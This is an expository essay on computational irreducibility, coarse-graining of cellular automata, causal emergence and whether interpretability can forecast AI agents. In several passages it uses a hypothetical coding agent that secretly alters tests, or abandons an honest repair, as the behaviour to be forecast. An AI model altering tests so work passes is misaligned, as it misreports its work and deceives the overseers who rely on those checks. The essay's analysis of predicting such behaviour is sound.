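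A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so fast with its size that nobody could ever finish a large case. Irreducibility concerns how the work of predicting a process compares with the work of running it, so an irreducible process can take very little computation. A thousand steps of a one-dimensional automaton, for example, take about a million cell updates, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. A long computation can also have a very short substitute. *Setting the Demons Loose* gives the example of bacteria that divide once per generation and never die. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs $2^n - 1$ additions to count them after $n$ generations. For 60 generations that is more than a billion billion additions, but doubling the number 60 times gives the same answer.

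The state of an automaton after $n$ steps is always decidable, because one can run it for $n$ steps and look. Undecidability can arise when a question has no time limit, such as whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out. Wolfram's book, on the Wolfram Science website, introduces both undecidability and intractability as consequences of irreducibility. The connection is plausible, since someone who can only watch a process run will never reach the end of an infinite future. But undecidability, intractability and irreducibility are different properties, and proving that a system has one does not establish the others.

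### A shortcut in rule 90

Each of Wolfram's 256 automata is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, so a rule is a list of eight next colors, one for each combination, and the rule's number is that list read as a binary number. In rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one neighbor is black, and white otherwise.

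Suppose the starting row has one black cell, at position 0. If black is 1 and white is 0, the rule adds the two neighbors and keeps only whether the sum is odd. One can put off that last part, add ordinary numbers all the way down, and check for oddness at the end. Each cell's number then counts the paths from the starting cell to it, where a path moves one place left or right at every step. To reach position $x$ after $t$ steps, a path needs $(t+x)/2$ moves to the right and the rest to the left. The number of such paths is a binomial coefficient, so the cell's color is

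$$c(x,t) = \binom{t}{\frac{t+x}{2}} \bmod 2$$

If $t+x$ is odd, no path arrives and the cell is white.

The binomial coefficient can be extremely large, but there is no need to calculate it. By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when $t$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ has a 1. For the cell at position 40 after 1,000 steps, $k$ is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Since 1,000 has a 1 in both places where 520 does, the cell is black. At position 42, $k$ is 521, or 1000001001. Its last digit is 1, but the last digit of 1111101000 is 0, so that cell is white.

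Simulating row by row up to row 1,000 takes 3 + 5 + … + 2,001 = 1,002,000 cell updates. The shortcut takes one addition, one halving and a comparison of ten binary digits. For a billion steps, simulation takes about a billion billion updates, while the shortcut compares 30 digits. Calculating a whole row directly also takes much less work, because the work grows in proportion to $n$, the number of cells to write down, while the work of simulation grows as $n^2$.

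Rule 90 produces a pattern of nested triangles. *Setting the Demons Loose* gives it as an example of the class of automata that look random, for which Wolfram claims that there is no alternative to simulation. Since path counting gives a shortcut for rule 90, a complicated appearance is evidently weak evidence of irreducibility. The shortcut depends on addition, which lets the effects of different cells pass through each other unchanged. In rule 30, a cell becomes black when exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. The second condition makes the effect of one cell depend on its neighbor, so the path-counting argument fails, though another argument may work.

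### A definition that someone could prove

Wolfram informally defines computational irreducibility as having to go through as many steps as the system does. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye show that this definition is hard to use. Read literally, it is too strict, because a program could store every row of an automaton with the colors reversed and reverse them back at the end. That program would never pass through the automaton's actual states, but nobody would call it a shortcut. A looser reading is too weak, because the fastest program for any one row just prints a stored copy of it. The definition therefore has to concern a single program that computes row $n$ for every $n$.

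They also considered measuring how complex the states are, or how much computation it takes to produce each one from its shortest description. Both measures fail for a process whose state is only a 0 or a 1, because such a state cannot be complex however hard it is to predict. They concluded that irreducibility lies in how the states depend on one another.

Their definition has three parts. First, $T(n)$ is the time that the fastest program needs to write out the first $n$ states of the process in order, given $n$. Second, a program is an *approximation* of the simulation if it writes out a series of results $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$ in order, and one fixed program can translate each $r_i$ into the true state $i$ in a time that is small compared with $T(n)/n$, the average time per step. The program with reversed colors was meant to pass this test. Third, a process is irreducible if every program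 that computes its $n$th state for every $n$ is an approximation of the simulation. Rule 90 is not irreducible, because the program that compares binary digits does not write out rows 1 to 999, even in altered form.

From this they prove that no program can compute the states of an irreducible process faster than simulation, except by a constant factor. By the definition, any program $M$ that computes the $n$th state also writes out results that are close to all the earlier states. Adding the translating program to $M$ turns each of these results into the true state. The new program is a full simulation, so it takes at least $T(n)$. The translations add very little time, so $M$ must already take about as long as a simulation. The converse does not follow, because a process might be impossible to speed up even though some equally slow program reaches its states by a completely different path.

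The words "except by a constant factor" are necessary because a well-known theorem shows that any Turing machine can be made to run ten or a thousand times faster, in steps, by having it handle more symbols at once. We can therefore distinguish a shortcut from a better machine only by the rate at which the time grows with $n$.

Zwirn (2013) revised the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. The translating program must write out a row, which takes time proportional to $n$, and for an automaton like rule 30 the average simulation step also takes time proportional to $n$. Requiring the translation to be much faster than a step would have ruled out such automata for a trivial reason, so the new definition lets it take about as long as a step. Zwirn also separated processes that are irreducible at every $n$ from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many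 values of $n$. If every second state of a process is 1 and the rest come from an irreducible process, half of its states are easy to predict, but the process still seems irreducible. Zwirn set aside some artificial problems that have no fastest program, because for each program there is another that is much faster.

### What the slowdown theorem covers

In *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), Jonathan Gorard, who worked at King's College London and at Wolfram's company, set out to prove that irreducibility occurs in physical systems. Gorard calls a computation on a given input reducible if some machine gets the same answer in fewer steps, counted exactly. The theorem is about systems in which a Turing machine controls a deterministic experiment. In the paper's example, the machine's output sets the position of a cannon that fires a particle at a sharp wedge, and detectors record whether the particle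 bounces up or down. Gorard concludes that at least one such system is irreducible.

The proof uses the same technique as Turing's proof about the halting problem. It assumes that a faster predictor always exists, then constructs a system whose machine runs the predictor on the system itself, reads off where the particle will go, and aims the cannon to send the particle the other way. The prediction is wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

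This result is narrow because it concerns a system built to run its own predictor and then do something other than what it predicts. Nobody has shown that rule 30 or a tornado does this. The argument also needs the predictor before it can build the machine, but the assumption supplies a predictor only for a machine that already exists. One predictor that worked for all such systems would close this gap. So the argument seems to establish that no single predictor can outrun every system, which is weaker than showing that there is one system no predictor can outrun. And if the input is fixed, a program that prints the stored answer will usually take fewer steps when steps are counted exactly, which is why Zwirn and Delahaye insisted on one program for every $n$.

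### The unproved cases

Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, wrote that nobody had yet proved that any function meets the definition of irreducibility. Rule 110 and Langton's ant were still only candidates. Langton's ant is an imaginary ant on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, and each time it changes the square's color and moves forward one square. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, and then it starts to build a straight road by repeating a pattern of 104 steps.

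The ant is a poor candidate for irreducibility if it starts on an all-white grid. Once it is building its road over untouched squares, nothing can interrupt it, and we can work out most of what we need to know about step $n$ from the remainder of $n$ divided by 104. If the ant is irreducible, it must be for other starting grids. The R pentomino is a poor candidate too. A program could store its first 1,103 steps and calculate every later state directly, because only still patterns, blinking patterns and departing gliders remain. It is therefore reducible in Zwirn's sense, though Bedau uses it as a main example of weak emergence. Irreducibility is defined by how the required computation grows as the number of steps increases without limit, whereas Bedau's definition concerns what it takes to derive one particular fact.

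The first list of candidates for irreducibility, which Zwirn and Delahaye gave in 2011, shows how easy it is to overlook a shortcut. It included the decimal digits of $2^n$, but you can get $2^{1000}$ by squaring $2^{500}$, without computing the powers in between. By 2013 Zwirn was using the same trick with powers of 3 as an example of a calculation that can skip intermediate values. The list also included the $n$th prime number, although mathematicians have long had ways of counting the primes below a given number without finding each one.

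In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's center column, the cells directly below its single black starting cell. They were whether the column ever begins to repeat, whether black and white appear equally often in the long run, and whether computing the $n$th cell takes at least about $n$ steps. A yes to the third would establish a modest form of irreducibility. It would also prove that the column never repeats, because in a repeating column anyone could find the $n$th cell with very little work, from the remainder when $n$ is divided by the length of the repeating block. In October 2026, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page about the problem, still described non-repetition as unproved, so the lower bound in the third question was unproved too.

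### Shortcuts that nobody had found

Two results from 2026 show that a long, unsuccessful search for a faster method proves little. The Fourier transform turns a series of $n$ measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. Computing it directly takes about $n^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about $n \log n$. It also gives a fast way to multiply long numbers. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, works through 1234 times 5678. He transforms the digits of both numbers, multiplies the results point by point, and transforms back. This gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens produces 7,006,652. For decades most experts thought that multiplying two $n$-digit numbers took at least about $n \log n$ steps.

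In October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms, found by AI, that do both tasks in slightly fewer steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the time for the Fourier transform as $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$ and does not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". For a billion billion measurements, the change in the exponent saves far less than a billionth of the work. Buterin adds that most of the recent AI-found algorithms have constant factors too large for the algorithms to make a difference at any practical size.

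On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ in the standard theoretical model, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that this holds up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the computer-verified proof. The result shows that a larger saving than the October algorithm's was possible, and it limits how much any algorithm of this type can save.

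Experts had also made the opposite mistake, long expecting a shortcut that does not exist. Many believed that one could multiply two matrices, which are square tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, in about $n^2$ steps, almost as fast as writing them down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that even the fastest method needs about $n^{9/4}$ steps.

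None of these tasks involves simulating a process over time, so the results do not bear directly on rule 30. They do undermine the argument that someone would have found a shortcut by now if one existed. The matrix proof is also encouraging for anyone hoping to establish irreducibility, because it shows that mathematicians or their machines can sometimes prove that no faster method exists. The October result exposes an awkward feature of Zwirn's definition, which ignores constant factors but not logarithms. An equally small saving for rule 30 would make it reducible under this definition, but no easier to forecast in practice.

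### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that even if someone proved a process irreducible, it might still be predictable. Much depends on what "irreducible" means, and the paper goes through several readings.

If computational irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, there may still be many algorithms that each give the right answer for a large group of inputs. If it means that prediction is NP-hard, no known method is both exact and reliably fast, but there may still be quick methods that come close enough. For example, people can seat wedding guests near their friends, although finding the perfect seating plan is NP-hard.

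The reading closest to Zwirn's is that no program has a lower order of growth than the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that two programs can have the same order of growth and different speeds. In the bacteria example, program B could double the number once per generation while program B′ gets the same result with many more operations. The time for both grows in proportion to the number of generations, but B always finishes first and can therefore predict the output of B′. Even the program that adds one bacterium at a time beats B′ for up to about ten generations. Similarly, a new computer can run the same program faster than an old one, so an observer with a faster calculator can go through all the same steps as the process and finish before it does.

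Scientists also rarely ask for exact answers. Meteorologists grade forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, one who claims to be 60% sure scores 0.48, and one who claims to be 90% sure scores a worse 0.66. Because prediction comes in degrees, Tabatabaei Ghomi holds that a theorem about perfect accuracy over unlimited time is little help in judging whether we can predict something. We may also be able to predict a less detailed description of an irreducible system.

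This leads to a dilemma for Bedau, who wrote in 2008 that simulation is the only route to an accurate and complete derivation of a weakly emergent property. If "accurate and complete" means perfect, every physical system counts as emergent, since no real forecast is perfect. If a lower standard is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only route. Saying that emergence comes in degrees, according to how much simulation a property requires, doesn't help much, because Hovda, who worked out such a measure, concedes that the amount depends on the formal system used for the derivation.

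Bedau has a good answer to the point about the faster calculator. Weak emergence is defined by how one has to get the answer, not by whether one gets it before or after the event. His imaginary supercalculator would finish before the event, but it would still have to go through every step. Program B likewise passes through every generation that B′ does. Zwirn makes a similar point about beings with much greater mental powers than ours. Langton's ant might not surprise them, but their powers would also have limits, and the ant's behavior would be irreducible whether or not it surprised them.

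The first half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. Weather forecasts are imperfect because instruments are imprecise and data are incomplete. A cellular automaton has neither problem, so we can reasonably demand an exact answer, and doing so does not make every automaton emergent. We can get exact answers for rule 90 by comparing a few digits, but nobody knows how to do the same for rule 30. A perfect standard therefore separates the easy cases from the apparently hard ones, at least for systems whose micro facts are all available.

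The objection about degrees is harder to answer. Checking whether a string of $n$ symbols reads the same backwards takes about $n^2$ steps on a one-tape Turing machine and about $n$ on a two-tape machine. The difference is as large as the one between simulating rule 90 and calculating its rows directly, so the choice of machine affects how much simulation a property seems to need. Zwirn sensibly fixes the type of machine in advance, but that is still a choice.

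Tabatabaei Ghomi is also right that irreducibility doesn't make an answer unobtainable. It limits only how the computation needed for exact answers grows with $n$, and sets no minimum for any particular row. Simulation can also be fast. Reaching the millionth row of rule 30 takes about a trillion cell updates, which an ordinary computer that packs 64 cells into each number can do within minutes.

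## Coarse-graining: predicting the whole without following every step

Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent altered the tests doesn't need to know every token it produced. Scientists usually don't need every detail either. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a tire from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, without knowing the position of a single molecule. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for replacing detailed states with fewer, broader ones that follow rules of their own. Even when the only way to predict a process's exact states is to simulate every step, it may be possible to predict its broad features without doing so.

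Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that even if irreducible processes are common in nature, physicists can do more than run simulations and watch. They point out that people usually want coarse or statistical information rather than infinite precision. The two physicists tested this idea on Wolfram's 256 simplest automata.

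### Blocks that follow a rule of their own

Their method cuts the row of cells into blocks of $N$ neighbors and chooses a map $P$ that gives each block a single color. This produces a shorter row of coarse cells. The task is then to find a second rule that gives the correct coarse row, with one coarse step for every $N$ steps of the original:

$$P\left(f_A^{\,Nt}(a)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\left(P(a)\right)$$

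Here $a$ is the starting row, $f_A$ is one step of the original rule, $f_B$ is one step of the coarse rule, and the superscripts give the number of steps. The left side means running the original rule for $Nt$ steps and then blurring the result. The right side means blurring the starting row and then running the coarse rule for $t$ steps. The two sides must be equal for every starting row and every $t$.

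Checking one coarse step is enough, because the same rule applies at every later step. A block's state after $N$ steps depends only on that block and the two beside it, so with blocks of three cells there are 512 arrangements of nine cells to check. The map fails if two arrangements have the same coarse colors now but lead to different coarse colors $N$ steps later, because no coarse rule could predict both.

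Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbors are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one neighbor is black. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of three and color a block black if it contains any black cell. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows 111 111 111 and 101 010 101 both become three black blocks. But three steps later the middle block of the first row is still 111, while the second row turned white after one step, so this map can't predict the middle block's color from the block colors alone.

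Israeli and Goldenfeld's map makes a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if the middle one was already black a step earlier. If it had been white, it could have turned black only by having exactly one black neighbor, and that neighbor, with a white cell beside it, would have turned white. Since the middle cell stayed black, it had a black cell on each side. Those two also stayed black, so the cells beyond them were black as well. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five, and by the same reasoning five only from seven and seven only from nine. A block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

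Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after $t$ steps only if it and the $t$ cells on each side were all black at the start. Checking 6,003 cells of the starting row for a white cell is therefore enough to determine whether a given block of rule 146 will be entirely black after 3,000 steps, while simulation would take about nine million cell updates. The answer is almost always no, because a random row practically never contains 6,003 black cells in succession. The coarse row soon turns white while rule 146 goes on producing its irregular pattern in the individual cells. The forecast is exact but doesn't show where the remaining black cells are.

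### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Some details of a starting row make no lasting difference. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005) found six-cell blocks in rule 146 that are interchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other in the starting row changes the history for only a few steps. They call such detail irrelevant. Merging interchangeable blocks reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 62 and eliminates 652 of the 2,048 possible 11-cell blocks. A coarse rule that omits only irrelevant detail still captures everything the original can do in the long run, so it is just as complicated.

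The map from rule 146 to rule 128 drops relevant detail. Replacing one block that isn't entirely black with another such block can have effects that spread through the later pattern without limit, yet both histories look the same after coarse-graining. A complicated rule can become a simple one only by losing detail of this kind.

Losing detail can also be useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the road into blocks of two places and record only whether a block contains zero, one or two cars. The number of cars in a block two steps later depends only on the numbers in that block and its neighbors, so the condition holds. The coarse picture shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It leaves out which of a block's two places a lone car occupies,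 but a traffic planner doesn't need to know that.

### The rules that resisted

The two physicists tried every way of mapping blocks of up to four cells onto two colors. They also ran a second search that starts by merging two kinds of block and merges more whenever the condition fails. Together, the searches coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and on the versions of those rules that swap left with right, black with white, or both. Rule 30 looks random, but rule 154 belongs to a class of rules whose patterns only repeat or nest, so how complex a rule looks is a poor guide to whether it can be coarse-grained.

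Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the 16 failures came from limited computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a faster search and extended it to blocks of seven cells, but still found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so these failures, like any unsuccessful search for a shortcut, don't prove that none exists.

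Coarse-graining may succeed more often with larger blocks. The table that gives a block's next state grows enormously with $N$, but the original rule's eight entries determine all of it, so it must be highly regular. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that this regularity makes valid maps common at large scales, and their experiments with randomly generated rules support this. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, also found that the proportion of rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size.

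These counts are a poor measure of how useful the coarse versions are. Of the 56 new coarse-grainings that Song and Grochow list, 32 lead only to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step, or to the equivalent rule that turns every cell black.

### Predicting a universal computer, and learning nothing

A successful coarse-graining can be uninformative, as rule 110 shows. Rule 110 is a universal computer, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as proven to be irreducible because they treat irreducibility and undecidability as equivalent. Yet they coarse-grained it to rule 0, using blocks of five cells. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. Their map colors that block black and the other 31 possible blocks white, so every block is white after one coarse step and stays white.

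The condition holds exactly for every starting row. Anyone can therefore predict the coarse state of a universal computer a billion steps ahead, but the prediction is only that an impossible pattern will not appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that these coarse dynamics are trivial, but they take the case to show that an irreducible system can be predictable in some respect.

The condition ensures that the coarse rule makes no mistakes, but a coarse description helps only if it keeps the property someone wants to know about. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney therefore use a further test, mutual information, to relate valid coarse-grainings to the emergent structure that these identify. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so a coarse cell that is always white has no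 mutual information with anything.

Some known coarse versions of rule 110 drop all the relevant detail, while the others drop only irrelevant detail. The second kind keep 63 of the 64 possible six-cell blocks, or 2,965 of the 4,096 possible 12-cell blocks. This can make a simulation faster by a constant factor, but the coarse rule is as hard to predict as the original.

Part of a system can be easy to predict even when the whole contains a universal computer. In one example from Israeli and Goldenfeld, each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves only rule 128, which is easy to predict. The example is artificial, since the letters and digits never affect each other. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more natural one in a universal automaton with 14 colors, designed by Albert and Culik. Its coarse version has four colors and copies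 every cell unchanged from one step to the next, which captures three kinds of lasting structure in the original. But the design leaves parts of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld had filled those parts with copying.

Suppose we sort the states of a coding agent's run by whether it has altered the tests yet. This map does not meet the condition, because runs that end with altered tests and runs that end honestly both start with the tests intact. A forecaster would also need a variable that is easy to track and helps predict what comes next, such as whether the agent has given up on an honest repair. Some researchers look for such variables inside the agent's neural network.

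### The special sciences and real patterns

Economists and biologists use coarse variables that nobody has derived from physics. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the independence of these "special sciences" in 1974. One of his examples was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes, checks and strings of shells can all serve as money, but they share no physical feature that would let a physicist state the law. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but denied that the categories of economics correspond to categories of physics. Similarly, in the traffic rule, many arrangements of cars count as the same coarse state.

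Unlike Fodor's laws, Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition allows no exceptions. This strictness makes their results clear, but it excludes most of the coarse laws people use, including the ideal gas law, which is only approximate. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), the physicist Didier Sornette uses the gas law to argue against Wolfram that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to find the right variables. This goes too far, because the success of a few variables in describing a gas doesn't show that every system has such variables. Nobody has found any for rule 30.

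If many coarse descriptions are possible, the patterns they pick out might exist only in the observer's mind. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test, using six computer-printed pictures of 900 dots each. All show five black bars on a white background, but with different amounts of random noise, and in the noisiest nobody can see the bars. Transmitting any of the pictures by listing every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data shorter than that list exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

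Suppose nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so a brief instruction for drawing the bars plus 90 bits of corrections will reproduce the picture exactly. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of corrections would be longer than the 900-bit picture. Even the best possible code would need about 730 bits, so the pattern is real but saves little. People often don't need an exact copy, though. Dennett notes that it may be enough to know that the picture shows bars with 25% noise, without knowing which dots are wrong.

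A quantity can be precisely defined without being useful. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a center of gravity, but it has no scientific use. The map from rule 110 to rule 0 also seems to be well defined but not useful.

The philosopher McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, so we need a way to tell which ones are evidence of something in the world. In an automaton, having a short description isn't enough, because even a disordered history can have one, as the R pentomino's does. Berenstain borrows a stricter and better test, that a real pattern must predict unobserved cases. A forecaster would also ask how much computation the pattern saves.

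Dennett was mainly asking whether beliefs exist. We predict what other people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and he thinks beliefs and desires are real in the way that patterns are. The predictions are far from complete. In chess, he writes, assuming that the opponent wants to win usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves. If there are thirty, that leaves three, which helps a player a great deal but is not enough to predict the course of the game.

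### Fewer variables in language models

In research on language models, "emergence" often means a sudden jump in ability as models grow. In one well-known comparison, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think this is the wrong use of the word. They say a system shows emergence when a description with far fewer variables can replace the detailed mechanism and still predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics does this for water, letting engineers use bulk quantities such as pressure and ignore individual molecules. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once they are known, adding molecular detail doesn't improve the prediction.

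A jump in test scores doesn't show that a network has coarse-grained variables. Krakauer and colleagues contrast gases, whose complicated behavior comes from simple, nearly identical parts, with systems that learn, which absorb complicated structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts a language model's weights individually, so an ability may come straight from the data. They argue that, in the limit, a network could match every detail of what it learned from without having a simpler internal model.

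One of their more promising candidates is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which summarizes the moves so far. However, another study described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the board representation to predict legal moves.

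Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete. To establish it, researchers would have to identify coarse variables inside the network and show that they explain or predict its behavior without reference to individual weights. Forecasters need something close to this, but such variables may not exist for every behavior. Krakauer and colleagues cite researchers at Anthropic who found that a faithful account of a model's mechanisms apparently needed an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". But that result came from one method, and a better one might find a smaller graph.

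They also argue that language models have not shown emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas. They made this argument in September 2025, before AI found the faster Fourier transform. Results like that leave little doubt about the models' capabilities, but don't show whether the models use compact ideas, because that depends on what happens inside them.

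### Causal emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues went further, claiming that causes can be stronger in a coarse description than in the detailed one. They measured this strength by effective information. To calculate it, we put a system into each of its states equally often, let it take one step, and work out how many bits of information the new state gives about the starting state.

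Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to one of those three, with equal probability. From D it stays in D. If we start it in each state equally often, all four states are equally likely after one step, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all the uncertainty if it was D, but otherwise leaves $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

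Merging A, B and C into one state, M, gives a system in which M always leads to M and D always leads to D. If the system starts in M and D equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state. Knowing the starting state removes all of that uncertainty, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence. It happens because merging the three states hides the random movement among them.

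The increase depends on how often we choose each starting state. We start in D half the time in the coarse system, but only a quarter of the time in the detailed one. If we instead start the detailed system in D half the time and in A, B and C a sixth of the time each, its effective information is exactly 1 bit, and the coarse description no longer has any advantage. Critics have objected to weighting the starting states equally, which produces the whole gain in this example.

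Hoel's defense is that scientists treat the states in their models as equal alternatives. Someone studying a light switch compares on with off without weighting them by the number of atoms involved.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revises the theory and proposes a measure that is supposed not to need this assumption. The measure is determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose A and B each lead at random to A or B, while C and D each lead at random to C or D. The old measure is 1 bit both before and after we merge each pair, so it finds no causal emergence. On the new measure, the detailed system scores ½, because its determinism is ½ and its specificity is 1, and the merged system scores 1. Hoel uses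 an eight-state version of this example to argue that the old theory missed real cases of causal emergence.

The new theory also measures what each scale adds to the score along a path from the detailed description through successively coarser ones, rather than choosing a single best scale. Hoel calls a system more complex when these gains are spread over many scales.

Hoel reports gains even when the calculation uses the frequencies with which states actually occur. But the objection about the choice of description still applies in another form, because the new measure divides by the greatest uncertainty possible for a system of that size. In the paired example, the starting state gives 1 bit of information about the next state in both descriptions, and the score doubles only because the divisor falls from 2 bits to 1.

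Someone also has to choose the coarse description. The review *Emergence (2025)* notes that Hoel's original theory requires choosing a coarse-graining strategy in advance. Trying every possible grouping is impractical for large systems, since eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to identify causal emergence in data using machine learning.

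Causal emergence is a reason to choose one description of a system over another, but it does not make the system harder to predict from its parts. Hoel says that one could in principle predict a thermostat's reading from the particles in the room, but that this would be a poor explanation because many other arrangements of particles would have given the same reading. An engineer deciding what to change in an agent might well prefer a coarse explanation for the same reason.

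### Whether the difficulty carries over

*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* argues that coarse descriptions usually don't make hard systems easy to predict. It claims that for a vast class of rules, most interesting coarse-grainings "inevitably inherit the full power of universal computation". The 63-color version of rule 110 fits this description. But the claim about "most" coarse-grainings depends on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture, and it excludes the easy cases without a clear test of what counts as "interesting".

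The paper also proves two narrower results. One concerns an automaton that acts as a universal Turing machine, and a coarse-graining that keeps only the symbol the machine is currently reading. If the tape holds a random string and the machine reads it one symbol per step, the coarse history is that string. No description of the history can then be much shorter than the string, even given the full rule.

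But anyone who knows the starting state can read the whole coarse history off the tape. The result therefore applies only to people who know the laws but not the starting state, like a forecaster who doesn't know which files an agent will read.

The other result is that no algorithm can always find the best coarse-graining, the one that leaves the least randomness unexplained for its length. The theorem does not rule out finding one good coarse description of one system, which is usually all a forecaster needs.

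The paper explains why physics has so many short laws despite these results. Symmetries in the detailed rules restrict what the coarse laws can be, and fluctuations in an average over $M$ weakly related parts shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, which is why the pressure of a gas hardly varies. The same arithmetic helps with the rate question. If a coding agent alters the tests in 3% of independent runs, then 10,000 runs will contain about 300 cases, and about 19 times in 20 the number will be between 265 and 335.

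## The argument that AI agents are irreducible, and the replies

Researchers who look for coarse variables inside a neural network hope to forecast what an agent will do without running it. Peter S. Park, whose background is in biology and social science, argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that they should expect little success. Park was writing about future AI systems with general intelligence. But the argument depends on how complex an agent is, not on any particular ability, so it would apply to a coding agent too. It has five steps:

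1. Large networks that come out of training resemble living things more than they resemble machines that engineers design part by part.
2. A living thing and its environment together form a computationally irreducible system.
3. An advanced AI agent and its environment therefore plausibly form one too.
4. The most efficient way to learn in detail what an irreducible system will do is to run it. Simplified models can make reliable forecasts, but only about a limited range of things.
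5. Studying the network's internals therefore offers no shortcut to what the agent will do in its environment.

For the comparison with living things, Park quotes Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, who likens how training shapes a network to how evolution shapes organisms. The claim about running irreducible systems is close to the definition of irreducibility, so there is little to dispute in it. The claim that agents are irreducible is doubtful, and so is the conclusion that their internals therefore can't help.

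### Forests and middle numbers

Park's evidence about living things comes from ecology. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, distinguish the accuracy of existing models from the best accuracy any model could achieve, which they call intrinsic predictability. Better data and models can close this gap, but they can't raise the limit. They argue that irreducibility keeps the limit low, and they give three reasons. Nobody can list in advance which features of a new environment will matter to a species. Species affect one another through dense networks, so one change sets off others that nobody can work out beforehand. And living things create new opportunities, as trees did for the plants that grow on them.

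Averaging makes a gas predictable, but Beckage and colleagues think it works only partly for a forest, where one can roughly predict the mix of species but not which tree will fill a particular gap. They call most ecosystems "small-to-middle-number systems", in which each part interacts mainly with its neighbors and local accidents matter. Park gives the same reason for doubting that networks will ever have a theory like the physics of gases.

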